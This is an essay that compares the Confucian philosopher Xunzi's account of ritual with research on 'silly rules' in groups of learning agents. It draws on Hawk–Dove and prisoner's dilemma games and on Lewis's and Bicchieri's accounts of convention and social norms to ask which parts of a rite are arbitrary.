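# Xunzi's theory of ritual and the use of arbitrary rules in groups of learning agents

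## Xunzi, ritual and the puzzle of rules without an evident purpose

Xunzi was a Chinese philosopher of the third century BCE and the third of the great classical Confucians, after Confucius and Mencius. He is best known for claiming that human nature is bad. His remedy was ritual (li 禮), which for him covered all the ceremonies, manners and graded entitlements that order conduct between people of different roles. He held that ancient sage kings invented ritual to give people's desires measured outlets and so stop them fighting over goods. Many of the rules he defended look pointless to an outsider. One sets the number of layers in a knight's coffin, and another requires mourners to bury untuned zithers.

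A similar puzzle has come up in research on artificial intelligence. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) used a mathematical model and computer simulations to argue that a group can gain from "silly rules", such as dress codes, which give nobody else a direct material benefit when one person follows them. They contrast these with important rules, such as a ban on speeding, which make other people safer when followed. A silly rule is also different from an arbitrary rule, whose content could have been different at no loss. Driving on the right, for example, is arbitrary but not silly. They study silly rules because AI systems that work among people will have to learn many human rules by watching, and many of the rules they see people enforce will have no visible function.

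### The man and his book

Xunzi means "Master Xun", and his full name was Xun Kuang. Evidence about his life is thin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, he was probably born around 310 BCE, and he died some time after 238 BCE, the year his patron, Lord Chunshen, was assassinated. The early sources disagree on whether he first travelled to Qi, the philosophical centre of the age, at fifteen or at fifty. The one ancient biography, by the historian Sima Qian, contains serious distortions.

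Xunzi lived during the Warring States period, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi* dates from 453 to 221 BCE. As rival states fought for control of China, rulers abandoned old customs and political systems in search of tighter control over people and resources. Philosophers moved between courts, advising rulers on how to restore order. The Confucians wanted to revive the ways of the past, and Xunzi thought the ritual system was the part most worth reviving. Instead, the state of Qin unified China in 221 BCE through strict law and harsh punishment, with the help of two of his former students, Li Si and Han Fei. That association hurt his reputation for most of the next two thousand years, as did his disagreement with Mencius, who had taught that human nature is good.

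When Xunzi called human nature (xing 性) bad, he meant that people who simply follow what they have from birth, above all their desires, end up in conflict. He did not think people were wicked, and he believed they could all become good through deliberate effort and models from outside themselves, chiefly ritual.

The *Xunzi* is a later compilation. Liu Xiang (79–8 BCE), a palace librarian, found 322 bundles of bamboo strips that he attributed to Xunzi, discarded 290 as duplicates and kept 32. Because there were so many duplicates, the essays had probably circulated separately for about two centuries. Scholars accept most of the 32 chapters as authentic, though a few scholars doubt even the famous chapter 23, "Human Nature is Evil". Xunzi did not arrange the chapters, and some are incoherent on their own, so readers have to assemble his theory of ritual from several places. The largest part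 is in chapter 19, the "Discourse on Ritual Principles".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four English translations of the Xunzi: Homer Dubs's (1927), Burton Watson's abridgement, John Knoblock's in three volumes (1988–94) and Eric Hutton's (2014). Knoblock's and Hutton's cover the whole text. Older works spell the name Hsün Tzu or Hsüntze.

### What li covers

"Ritual" is a poor translation of li because the English word suggests a religious service. Seiwert, in *Xunzi*, a short introduction to translated excerpts, describes li as all civilised behaviour, of which sacrifice is only one part. Xunzi's own examples range from the burial of kings to a hungry young man who does not dare to eat before his elders.

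Xunzi describes funerals in the most detail. The University of Würzburg's course handout *Xunzi Excerpts* reprints passages from Knoblock in which the coffins of the Son of Heaven (the supreme king) have seven layers, those of a feudal lord five, those of a grand officer three and those of a knight two. Clothing, food offerings and ornaments follow similar scales. If the mourners do not wash the dead person's hair, they comb it exactly three times; if they do not bathe the body, they wipe it exactly three times with a wet towel. The castrated criminal ranks lowest. His family, in everyday clothes, buries him after dark in a coffin three inches thick and returns to business as though nobody had died. Xunzi calls this the ultimate disgrace. A system that honours people by degrees can therefore also punish a man by withholding the honours.

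In the ritual tradition, rules of rank also governed the living, including who could wear which colours and who could ride in a carriage. Xunzi describes a village drinking ceremony in which the host goes in person to fetch the guest of honour while the other guests make their own way, and each drinker toasts the next in order of age. He thought that people learned from taking part. The separate treatment of the chief guest marks the difference between noble and base, and the toasts show that a group can rank its members by age without excluding anyone.

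At the level of the state, ritual included sacrifices, the marshalling of troops, and ceremonies for eclipses and droughts. Music was closely related to ritual. Xunzi gave it its own chapter and credited it to the same sages, who in his view had composed it to give strong feelings an orderly outlet.

### Rules that seem to serve nothing

Xunzi recognized that much of ritual had no practical use. The grave goods in chapter 19 are deliberately unusable. The reed pipes are whole but out of tune, the pottery is unfinished, and the mourners bury the carriage without its reins and take the horses home. He explains that mourners treat the dead as if they had only moved house while making clear that nobody will use the goods, and that both gestures deepen the expression of grief.

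Xunzi writes in chapter 17 that if you pray for rain and it rains, this is the same "as when you do not pray for rain and there is rain". The ceremony has no effect on the weather, but he thinks officials should hold it anyway because it embellishes the occasion. Educated people understand it that way, while ordinary people take it for something supernatural. He treats sacrifice to ancestors similarly. In Seiwert's excerpts, the celebrant sets out the dishes as though someone were going to taste them, and weeps when the guests leave as though someone had departed with them. Xunzi thus rejects the reason most participants would have given for these rites but keeps the duty to perform them, so he needs another account of what they are for.

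Xunzi's Mohist opponents, followers of Mo Di (died around 390 BCE), held that music wasted resources. Xunzi replied that they had counted the resources music used but overlooked its effect on people's feelings and, through those, on the cohesion of a state.

Modern manners include many rules that people care about even though breaking them leaves nobody poorer or less safe. A guest might wear a bright yellow suit to a funeral, a man might keep his hat on in church, or a diner might start before the host has sat down. People will remember the yellow suit for years, yet they may well overlook a friend driving a little over the speed limit, which does put others at risk. If groups enforced rules in proportion to the harm that violations cause, people would object more to the speeding than to the suit.

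Rules without an evident purpose are hard to study in one's own society, because they look like good sense to the people who follow them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore take their example from a distant group, the Awá of Brazil, hunter-gatherers who now live in small numbers on reservations. They draw on a 2011 ethnography by González-Ruibal, Hernando and Politis. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Each arrow is 1.4 to 1.7 metres long, matched to its owner's height, and is buried with him. The men use only dark feathers. They smoke every part over a grill, including the feathers, and then keep the arrows warm in smoke unless they store them in bundles in the rafters. Smoking may make the shafts harder and straighter, but it has no obvious benefit for the feathers. The men also make more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season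 they carried 402 arrows and used 9, and they shot most of the game with a shotgun.

The treatment of the one man who does it differently suggests that the others are following a rule, rather than just a habit or a sensible wish for spares. His arrows are 2.3 metres long and carry bright feathers, and the others mock him. The ethnographers write that he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village, and that his strange arrows "are another sign of his loss of 'Awá-ness'". The details have meaning for the Awá: bright feathers belong to the headbands and bracelets that women make for men's religious rituals, and to the world of spirits and ancestors, while fire and cooking are associated with masculinity and the divine.

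The others' mockery of this one man is fair evidence that they expect arrows of a certain kind. His isolation is weaker evidence, because it could have come first. A man who has already drifted away from the village might stop caring what his arrows look like, and the ethnographers describe the arrows as one symptom among several. The case is still enough for the argument, because the arrows work whether or not they are dark and warm, and people react when someone makes them differently. The researchers who introduced the term "silly" for such rules chose the word to provoke, and they say plainly that the rules are not silly to the groups that keep them.

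### Norms, sanctions and bystanders

A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and are ready to sanction one another for breaking. A sanction is any penalty that people impose on a violator. Courts impose formal sanctions such as fines, but most sanctions are small and easy to impose, like the jokes about the long arrows or a withheld invitation. Written rules are an unreliable guide to the norms in force. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a numerical speed limit leaves room for judgement, for example about whether visibility was poor or children were nearby, and that much of the enforcement happens through informal criticism and exclusion. A newcomer therefore has to watch what the group punishes to learn its norms.

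A thief's victim has an obvious motive to hit back. In third-party punishment, someone the violation did not harm sanctions the violator, as when a passer-by shouts at the thief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as the distinctive feature of human groups, citing among other work a 2012 study that found none in chimpanzees. Third-party punishment lets a group deter acts that the victim alone would be too weak to deter.

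Silly rules depend entirely on third-party enforcement. Nobody suffers a material loss when a man wears the wrong feathers, so anyone who objects is a third party. These rules are puzzling because following them takes time and goods, enforcing them takes effort and may provoke a quarrel, and neither the follower nor the enforcer appears to get anything back.

Xunzi did not expect ritual to replace punishment entirely. Confucius seems to have believed that a sage king's example would make penalties unnecessary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Xunzi as less hopeful, in line with his view of human nature. On its account, he thought some people would always break the law and even a sage king would have to punish them, though rarely.

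### Agents that learn

Many of the experiments relevant to the puzzle use reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a computer program learns from trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, which may be negative. It gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the largest total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. If a harmful food causes illness only many steps later, after the agent has eaten a dozen other things, the agent has trouble working out which food was responsible. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Rewards can also come from other agents. If one agent can penalize another, the penalty is a negative reward, which lets experimenters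 simulate sanctions.

In a multi-agent simulation, many such programs share one environment, so each agent's best choice depends on what the others do, which may change as they learn. The experimenter sets the rules of the world, runs it many times, changes one feature (adding a silly rule, for example) and compares the results. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is able to produce an effect under the stated assumptions. Showing whether the same mechanism operated in ancient China or among the Awá requires evidence from people.

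The 2018 simulation is simpler than this description suggests, because its agents do not use reinforcement learning. Each group has 100 members, and each member is permanently either a punisher or a non-punisher. Members know from the start which actions break the rules, so they have to learn only how many other members are punishers. After each encounter they update their estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and then decide whether to stay in the group or leave.

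Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe how a machine could go wrong among the Awá if it learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and infers which rewards would explain the behaviour. The machine might well infer that the point of an arrow is to hit game, leave out the smoked feathers as wasted effort, and make arrows that work well but offend everyone in the village.

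### Two literatures that do not meet

Scholars of Xunzi and the researchers who build these models do not appear to read each other. The 2018 paper draws on economics, law, psychology and computer science, but cites nothing on Xunzi or Confucian thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's bibliography on Xunzi consists mostly of work by sinologists and philosophers, and lists no game theory or AI research. Its closest links to social science are the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown and an essay by Robert Campany that compares Xunzi with the sociologist Émile Durkheim. Two reference lists are not enough to judge two whole fields, but no work connecting them has come to light. The comparison drawn here is new, and specialists in either field have not had a chance to correct it.

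Xunzi would probably have objected that the content of a silly rule makes no difference in the 2018 model. He denied that just any set of rituals would work, because he thought the sage kings' rites matched distinctions that human beings draw by nature, such as those between old and young. The model's agents have no elders, lords or guests of honour, and differ only in whether they punish.

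## How ritual is meant to end conflict over scarce goods

Elders, lords and guests of honour matter to Xunzi because he thought that equals could not live together in peace. He expected two people who want the same thing to fight over it if neither has a reason to give way, and the fighting to make everyone poorer. Ritual gives people that reason. He sets out the argument in a short passage at the start of chapter 19, and chapters 9 and 10 fill in much of what it leaves out.

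### The opening of chapter 19

The passage, which the University of Würzburg's handout reprints in Knoblock's translation, makes six claims:

1. People have desires from birth.
2. People who lack what they desire will look for some way to get it.
3. If they seek without measure or limit, they will struggle with one another.
4. Struggle leads to disorder, and disorder leads to poverty.
5. The ancient kings hated this disorder, so they established ritual and rightness in order to divide things among people, nourish their desires and supply what they sought.
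6. Under these rules desires do not use up the goods and the goods do not fall short of the desires, so the two sustain each other over time.

Desire and seeking lead to struggle only when people want the same things and there is not enough for everyone. In chapter 10, Xunzi says that people all desire the same things, and that their desires are many while the things that satisfy them are few (Hutton's translation, quoted in Wang 2023, *For the Common Good*). Affection does little to prevent this. In chapter 23, Xunzi imagines brothers with property to divide and says they would fight each other for it if they simply followed their inborn fondness for gain.

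He also thought that desire had no natural limit. In chapter 4 he writes that people want meat to eat, embroidered clothes to wear, chariots and horses to travel with, and then surplus wealth on top. Even with all this, they would not be satisfied as long as they lived. This makes the last of the six claims puzzling, because no stock of goods could satisfy unlimited desires. The claim can be true only if ritual changes what people go after.

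### Desires stay, seeking changes

Some thinkers of Xunzi's time proposed to restore order by eliminating desires, or at least reducing them. Xunzi rejects both proposals in chapter 22. He says that having desires separates the living from the dead and has nothing to do with whether a state is orderly or chaotic. He thinks people who want to abolish desires have not worked out how to guide them.

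*Xúnzǐ on Desire*, an entry on the Chinese-philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, argues that Xunzi treats desires much as he treats the natural world, as a constant background to which people have to respond. On this reading, people must change how they act on their desires, which Xunzi calls seeking, and their approval or disapproval decides how they act. The entry also argues that, for Xunzi, desire does not motivate people at all. That is hard to reconcile with the opening of chapter 19, where people who lack what they desire cannot help seeking it. The weaker claim, that ritual changes how people seek things but leaves their desires in place, fits both chapters.

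Funerals show how this works. A son wants to honour his dead father, and without a limit he might ruin himself doing it, or feel shamed by a neighbour who spent more. Under the graded scale for coffins, a knight's has two layers. By providing two, a knight's son honours his father fully, and he has no reason to compete with the grand officer's three. Xunzi says these scales satisfy people's yearnings. Ritual limits what each person may seek, but it is also meant to ensure that he gets it.

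Providing for people's desires is as important as limiting them, because people who were only required to want less would be as frustrated as before. In chapter 9, Xunzi therefore says the ruler must provide for people, which includes looking after orphans and widows and helping the poor.

### Divisions and the strength of groups

In chapter 19, allotting goods prevents conflict, but chapter 9 makes a stronger claim, that people could not form communities at all without allotments. In Watson's translation (*Basic Writings of Mo Tzu, Hsun Tzu, and Han Fei Tzu*), fire and water have energy but no life, plants have life but no intelligence, and birds and beasts have intelligence but no "sense of duty", his phrase here for rightness. Human beings have all four. They are weaker than oxen and slower than horses, but they can put both to work because they organize themselves into a society. Their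 sense of duty lets them set up the divisions that make this possible. Divisions based on rightness bring harmony, then unity, then strength, which lets people master other creatures and live safely in houses. Without divisions, people quarrel, fall into chaos, split apart and become too weak to do any of this.

As Wang notes, the sinologist Derk Bodde objected in 1991 that bees, ants and many larger animals also organize themselves. He was right, and this weakens Xunzi's contrast between people and animals, but Xunzi's claim about people holds up better. A worker bee takes up its work by instinct, while in Xunzi's account all people start with the same desires and none is born a farmer or a minister. Something therefore has to sort them into roles and make them accept the result.

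Chapter 10 gives a practical reason for the sorting. A person needs the products of a hundred crafts, but even the most capable cannot practise every craft or fill every post. An allotment is therefore a job as well as a share. In Xunzi's well-run kingdom, farmers have tools without carving or firing anything, artisans have grain without ploughing, and people in the mountains have plenty of fish. The king takes a tenth of the harvest, charges nothing at the markets and lets goods circulate freely.

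The rules also limit when people may take things. Nobody may carry an axe into the forest while the trees are putting out new growth, or use nets or poison in the lakes while the fish are breeding. As a result, Xunzi says, people have all the wood they need and more fish than they can use. These closed seasons are the clearest example of what he means by goods and desires sustaining each other. Limiting the catch in spring leaves fish for people who will want them in autumn.

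This evidence supports some of Xunzi's rules better than others. Closed seasons and the division of labour clearly raise output. Displays of rank, such as a seven-layered coffin, use up timber and other goods, so they can contribute to prosperity only indirectly, by helping to keep the social divisions in place.

### The argument as a game

Xunzi argues that equality leads to conflict. In chapter 9 he writes that "two men of equal eminence cannot govern each other", and that people with equal power and the same likes and dislikes will inevitably quarrel. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers a way to test this. The Hawk–Dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith developed in the 1970s to study fights between animals, suits Xunzi's case well.

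Two people want the same good, which is worth 4 to either of them. Each decides whether to fight for it or yield, without knowing what the other will do. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter takes everything. If both yield, they split the good. If both fight, they lose a combined 6 to injuries, damage and wasted time, so on average each ends up with half of 4 − 6, which is −1. The table gives one person's payoff in each case.

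| | The other person fights | The other person yields |
|---|---|---|
| You fight | −1 | 4 |
| You yield | 0 | 2 |

It is better to yield to someone who will fight and to fight someone who will yield. If nothing distinguishes the two people, everybody behaves alike and fights with the same probability *p*. Fighting then brings −*p* + 4(1 − *p*) on average, and yielding brings 2(1 − *p*). People switch to whichever choice brings more, so the situation is stable only when the two amounts are equal. This happens at *p* = 2/3, where each person expects about 0.67. Both people fight in four encounters out of nine. These fights destroy an average of about 2.67 per encounter, or two thirds of the value of the good, which is Xunzi's step from struggle to poverty.

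Sharing would give each of them 2, but they cannot rely on it, because anyone who expects the other to share can get 4 by fighting. This result matches Xunzi's view that two equals with the same desires have a peaceful solution available but no way to maintain it.

Suppose the two people can now see which of them is older, and everyone expects the senior to take the good. A junior who faces a senior ready to fight gets 0 by yielding and −1 by fighting, so he yields. A senior who faces a junior ready to yield gets 4 by taking the good and 2 by yielding, so he takes it. Neither can gain by breaking the rule alone. Nobody fights, and the average payoff rises from 0.67 to 2. The payoffs in the table have not changed, so the two people want the good as much as before. Only their behaviour has changed, as in the chapter 22 account of desire.

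The rule fails if the two disagree about who is senior, because then both may fight. Xunzi's king fixes the type of clothing people wear, the size of their houses and the number of their servants, and assigns mourning vessels by social rank. Xunzi's stated reason for these rules is "reviving the old". In the game, such rules would also let two strangers tell at a glance who should give way.

A rule giving scarce goods to the junior person would stop the fighting as well as one giving them to the senior. The seniority rule is therefore a convention in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, a regularity that each person prefers to follow as long as the others do, though a different one would have worked as well. Xunzi would not have accepted this description, because he thought the distinction between old and young was natural.

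### The permanent junior

The average of 2 doesn't show how each person fares. Someone who is the junior in every encounter always gets 0, which is less than the 0.67 he could expect if there were no rule. He will still obey, because fighting a determined senior would leave him worse off. A rule like this can last for generations against the interests of a whole class of people, because each of them has a good reason to follow it, even though they would all have had a good reason to reject it if anyone had asked them beforehand.

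Chapter 9 touches on the difficulty. *Xunzi on Poverty*, another entry on the same blog, points to a passage in which Xunzi seems to argue that some people must be poor (*pin*) and others rich so that nobody falls into desperate poverty (*qiong*). Applied to the game, this means that the junior may get less than the senior but must get more than the 0.67 that everyone gets in a world of struggle. The rule "the senior takes everything" fails this test. Xunzi's actual rules might pass it, for reasons he gives in different chapters.

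Most of Xunzi's rules leave something for people at the bottom. Even a castrated criminal gets a coffin and three layers of grave cloth. In chapter 4, the former kings first sort people into noble and base, old and young, capable and incapable, and then bring their salaries into proper balance. A junior is better off with a rule than without one if it gives him more than one sixth of the good, so he gains even when the senior takes three quarters.

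Sharing creates its own problem, though. A senior who knows that the junior will yield can take all 4 instead of 3, and the junior cannot credibly threaten to fight for his share, because fighting still brings him −1. Something outside the encounter, perhaps a penalty or the senior's own sense of rightness, has to make the senior lose more than 1 by being greedy. Xunzi also reminds rulers that the common people can act together. In a saying he quotes in chapter 9, the ruler is a boat and the people are the water that carries it and can capsize it.

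Roles that change with age are a more elegant solution, because everybody who lives long enough gets a turn as the senior. A person who is junior in half of his encounters and senior in the other half averages a payoff of 2, and he does better than he would without the rule if he is senior in more than one encounter in six. Someone who is junior for the first half of his life and senior for the second still comes out ahead if he gives the second half more than a fifth of the weight of the first, but someone who dies young does worse than he would without the rule.

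Only some of Xunzi's roles change with age. A younger brother never becomes the elder, and a wife never becomes a husband. Xunzi also lists ruler and subject among the relationships that last for ten thousand generations. He does allow movement between ranks. The king honours the worthy and employs the able, and nobody gets a position at court by luck alone. A farmer with a real chance of office might reasonably accept a low place in the meantime, but if his chance is one in a thousand, his low place is nearly permanent.

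Xunzi could also answer that order produces more to share. *From Virtue to Duty* (Huang, 2025) quotes a passage from chapter 10 of the *Xunzi* in which good government has enriched superiors and subordinates alike. Growth cannot help someone whose share is nothing, but it makes a small share worth more. A tenth of a single good is worth 0.4 to the junior, which is less than he would get in the state of struggle. If peace doubles the number of goods, a tenth of each gives him 0.8 in total, and the rule passes the test. Xunzi asserts this growth without measuring it. It is easy to believe that irrigation and closed fishing seasons produce it, but harder to believe that the finer gradations of rank do.

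The outcome also depends on whether order brings more goods or more valuable ones. If each good is worth 8 and a fight still does 6 in harm, two people who fight each get 1 on average. The junior would then rather fight than yield, even if yielding got him a share of 0.8. People who would never fight over a dish of food may think a throne or a fertile valley worth a war.

All these replies compare ritual only with chaos, which makes ritual look better than it would beside other peaceful rules. Two people could toss a coin, or let whoever arrived first take the good. Either rule would stop the fighting in the game, give each person an average of 2 over time and create no permanent junior. The model supports Xunzi's claim that people need some recognized difference between them to settle a dispute, but not his claim that the difference must be one of rank.

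His other argument for rank is that a society needs people who can direct others. "Where there is equality among the masses, it will be impossible to employ them," he writes. This is a reasonable argument for unequal authority, since somebody has to decide when to open the sluice gates. It does not explain why that person should also be richer, a question *Xunzi on Poverty* raises. The paper mentions the possibility that Xunzi assumed wealthy people tend to acquire power. If so, he would have seen equal wealth as a threat to the chain of command.

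### When fighting is cheap

The seniority rule works because a fight does more harm than the good is worth. If the harm were 2 instead of 6 and nothing else changed, two people who both fight would get (4 − 2)/2 = 1 each. Against a fighter, fighting would bring 1 and yielding 0. Against someone who yields, fighting would bring 4 and yielding 2. Fighting would therefore be the better choice whatever the other person does, so both would fight and get 1, although both would get 2 if they both yielded. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

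Assigning roles does not end the conflict in a prisoner's dilemma. A junior who yields to a senior gets 0 and one who fights gets 1, so he fights even when everyone knows who the senior is. In the Hawk–Dove game, by contrast, the person who should give way is glad to do so once both people know the roles. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rule can survive only if somebody punishes the junior by more than 1 for fighting, or if he comes to care about something besides the contested good. Xunzi's claim that allotments by themselves bring peace would then be much weaker, because peace would depend on the penalties.

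Xunzi's description of struggle mostly suggests that fighting is very harmful, since it leads to disorder and exhaustion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people did not enjoy conflict and fell into it because they knew no better. But in the game, only the harm to the fighters themselves matters. When two lords go to war, much of the damage falls on farmers whose fields lie in the way. If a war does 6 units of damage in total but only 2 to the two lords, the lords are in a prisoner's dilemma while their subjects suffer the rest.

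Xunzi's closed seasons have the same structure. A fisherman who puts out a net while the fish are breeding gains whether or not the others hold back, and the loss is spread over everyone who uses the lake. Ranking fishermen by age will not stop him. Xunzi relies on enforcement as well as manners. His list of officials in chapter 9 includes a director of resources, who enforces the rules on woods and fish, and a minister of justice, who uses the "five punishments" as a warning. Watson lists these as tattooing, cutting off the nose, cutting off the feet, castration and death.

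### Hobbes and the need for a ruler

Xunzi's view of punishment is close to that of Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power over them would live in a state of war. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Hobbes's phrase "poor, nasty, brutish, and short" to describe the life Xunzi expected people to lead without ritual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resemblance superficial, but the two men's explanations of conflict are strikingly similar. Hobbes traced quarrels partly to the rough equality of human strength, which gives rivals equal hopes of getting what they want, and Xunzi traced them to people having equal rank and the same desires.

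Neither Xunzi nor Hobbes wanted to suppress desire. Hobbes thought the wish for a comfortable life was one of the passions that incline people to make peace. He relied mainly on fear to prevent conflict, so in the game his sovereign lowers the payoff from fighting until nobody wants to fight. Xunzi used punishments too, but his ritual works mainly by giving people a secure and limited supply of what they want. He also expected practicing ritual to change people over time. In chapter 23, brothers who quarrel over property would give it away to their countrymen once ritual had transformed them. A model with fixed payoffs cannot represent that change.

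Huang identifies three features of Hobbes's contract: a trade of natural freedom for security, a sovereign with full authority to compel, and the implied consent of the people. Xunzi's account includes compulsion but no contract, since in chapter 19 the kings act because they hate the disorder, without anyone else's agreement. In Huang's account, duty and interest support each other without one being traded for the other. Following the sinologist David Nivison, Huang understands rightness as the painful awareness of a duty one has not done, and argues that institutions can use this feeling to get people to do public work. Huang acknowledges that this interpretation may be controversial among scholars of Confucianism.

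The difference is clearest in war. John Locke objected to Hobbes that self-interest cannot be the whole basis of duty, because some duties, such as fighting in a battle, require great personal sacrifice. Hobbes could answer that people have no duty to sacrifice themselves. Xunzi claims in chapter 10 that subjects will happily die for superiors who have been loyal, trustworthy and even-handed. The Hawk–Dove game can explain why a junior gives up a good to avoid a worse loss, but not why anyone would die for a lord, so Xunzi needs rightness to explain more than the game can.

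Both philosophers also needed a ruler, though for partly different purposes. Hobbes's sovereign mainly enforces agreements, while Xunzi's ruler must first draw the divisions. In chapter 9 Xunzi defines the ruler as someone good at organizing people in society, and Watson points out that this is a pun, because the words for "ruler" (*chün*) and "to form a group" (*ch'ün*) sound alike. The game partly supports this distinction. When fighting does the fighters serious harm, people need a shared expectation about who gives way, and can then mostly police themselves. When it does them little harm, they also need Hobbes's sovereign.

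The ruler has such a large role in the system that he can do great harm, and Wang observes that Xunzi's high expectations of him could lead to centralized, authoritarian rule. Xunzi relies on subjects refusing to help a bad king, and gives them no contract to invoke or formal right to remove him. A tyrant who goes to war with a good king has to use his own people as soldiers, and Xunzi asks why they would fight for a man they hate against one they love.

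## What is arbitrary in a ritual, and what keeps an arbitrary rule in force

A seniority rule, a coin toss and a rule of first possession would each stop the fighting in the Hawk–Dove game, so a group could use any of them. But a member who insists on tossing a coin when the others defer to age will end up in fights. The philosophers David Lewis and Cristina Bicchieri have given exact definitions of rules that people follow because others do. These definitions can help identify which parts of a rite could have been different, and what disadvantages the alternatives would have had.

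### Lewis's definition of a convention

Lewis's *Convention* (1969) took up David Hume's eighteenth-century question of how people come to act together when nobody has promised anything. Hume's example was two men rowing a boat, who fall into a common stroke without agreeing on one. Lewis treated such cases as coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their actions and have more than one way to do it. For example, two friends want to dine together and like two restaurants equally well, but cannot reach each other to choose one.

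As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition, a regularity R in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if five things are true:

1. All members of the population follow R.
2. Each member expects the others to follow it.
3. Their preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly the same.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform to R, provided that at least all but one do.
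5. There is some other regularity, incompatible with R, that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it.

These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

Driving on the right in the United States meets all five conditions. I keep right because I expect oncoming drivers to keep right, and they expect the same of me, so the practice continues even where there are no police. When almost everyone keeps right, I want the remaining drivers to do so too, since they might hit me. The rule is arbitrary because driving on the left would have worked equally well. An arbitrary rule can still be expensive to change. When Sweden moved its traffic from left to right overnight in September 1967, it had to rebuild junctions and replace or convert buses.

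The seniority rule is a convention only in a looser sense than Lewis's. A junior who yields would prefer that the senior also yield and share the good, so he does not want everyone to follow the rule. The economist Robert Sugden argued that self-enforcing rules of this kind, such as the rule that whoever already holds a thing keeps it, should also count as conventions.

Lewis's common-knowledge condition implies that people who follow a convention know it has an alternative. Tyler Burge objected in 1975 with the example of an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because it arose through historical accident and they could have learned, with similar effort, another that served roughly the same purpose. On this view, people can follow an arbitrary rite while sincerely believing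 that no other would do, as many of Xunzi's contemporaries surely did.

More recent work treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman (2019) tie it to how likely a solution was to emerge and, once it had emerged, to last. Cailin O'Connor (2021) measures it by the likelihood of emergence and concludes that "almost everything is at least a little conventional".

### Arbitrary and silly

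Rules fall into four groups, because a rule can be arbitrary, silly, both or neither. The rule about which side of the road to drive on, for example, is arbitrary but not silly.

| | Another rule would have served as well | Another rule would have served worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Following it benefits others directly** | Driving on the right | Leaving fish alone while they breed |
| **Following it gives others no direct material benefit** | Wearing a necktie to the office | Staying away from feasts while in mourning |

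A rite can lack practical use without its content being arbitrary. The timing of a closed fishing season is not arbitrary, because it depends on when fish breed. The choice of a necktie is arbitrary, since it could have been a sash. A mourner's absence from feasts feeds nobody and protects nobody, so it is "silly" in the technical sense of having no practical use. Its content is still not arbitrary, because a rule requiring the bereaved to give parties would be a worse way of expressing grief.

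Dress codes also test Lewis's account of why rules last. The philosopher Wayne Davis doubts that fashions solve coordination problems, since we usually do not care how other people dress. When people do care, as with a yellow suit at a funeral, they expect the guest to dress properly and disapprove when he does not. Lewis thought conventions would tend to become norms in this way, because a person who breaks one acts against his own preferences and everyone else's, and so invites reproach. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since people could in principle keep a convention without ever thinking it wrong to break it.

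### Bicchieri's definition of a social norm

Mutual convenience is not enough to keep a rule in force when the rule asks people to give up something they want. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, reserves the term "social norm" for such rules. She classes etiquette and traffic rules as conventions, because following them does not clash with self-interest. A social norm applies where people's interests conflict but they could all gain by cooperating.

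A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to a type of situation, and prefer to follow it there provided they hold two beliefs. The first, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, is that enough others follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough others expect them to follow it. Some people need no further reason to conform, because they accept that the others have a legitimate claim on them. Others conform only if they also think that those who expect it may reward or punish them.

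Bicchieri's example of how this works is a prisoner's dilemma. If both people cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, he gets 4 and the other gets 0. Someone who cares only about the money defects whatever the other does. Someone who has accepted a norm of cooperation likes mutual cooperation best, mutual defection next, cheating a cooperator third and being cheated least. She therefore does best by matching the other person. The norm has turned the dilemma into a coordination game, but if she stops trusting the others to keep the norm, the game becomes a dilemma again and she defects.

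Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist without anybody visibly following it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could put them in debt by offering to help. People who take such trouble to avoid situations where a rule applies clearly believe that the rule is in force. Other researchers have disputed Turnbull's portrait of the Ik, but the logic does not depend on it.

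By these definitions, many of Xunzi's rites are social norms rather than conventions. A family saves timber by skimping on a coffin, and a son who mourns for two years loses two years' work, so each has a reason to do less than the rite requires.

### Taking the rites apart

The arbitrary part of a ritual is easiest to see in the rules for coffins. Xunzi's scale runs from seven layers for the supreme king down to two for a knight. The *Record of Rites*, an early compilation of Confucian ritual texts, gives different numbers. In James Legge's translation, *The Lî Kî*, the king has a fivefold coffin, a prince a threefold one and a great officer a twofold one. The two books may not be counting the same layers. If they are, the numbers varied while the ranking stayed the same, as one would expect if the numbers were arbitrary. A scale of four, three, two and one would keep every distinction and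 use less wood.

Even the direction of the scale is partly a matter of custom. The same passage in Legge's translation lists occasions on which having less is a sign of higher rank. The king sacrifices to Heaven with a single animal, and a prince who receives him serves a single bullock. The link between the scale and rank is much harder to change. A coffin scale based on age would honour different people, and Xunzi would have counted that as a loss. A single family cannot change even a small detail of the custom on its own. If a knight's son uses one coffin layer while other knights' sons use two, his neighbours will think him a miser.

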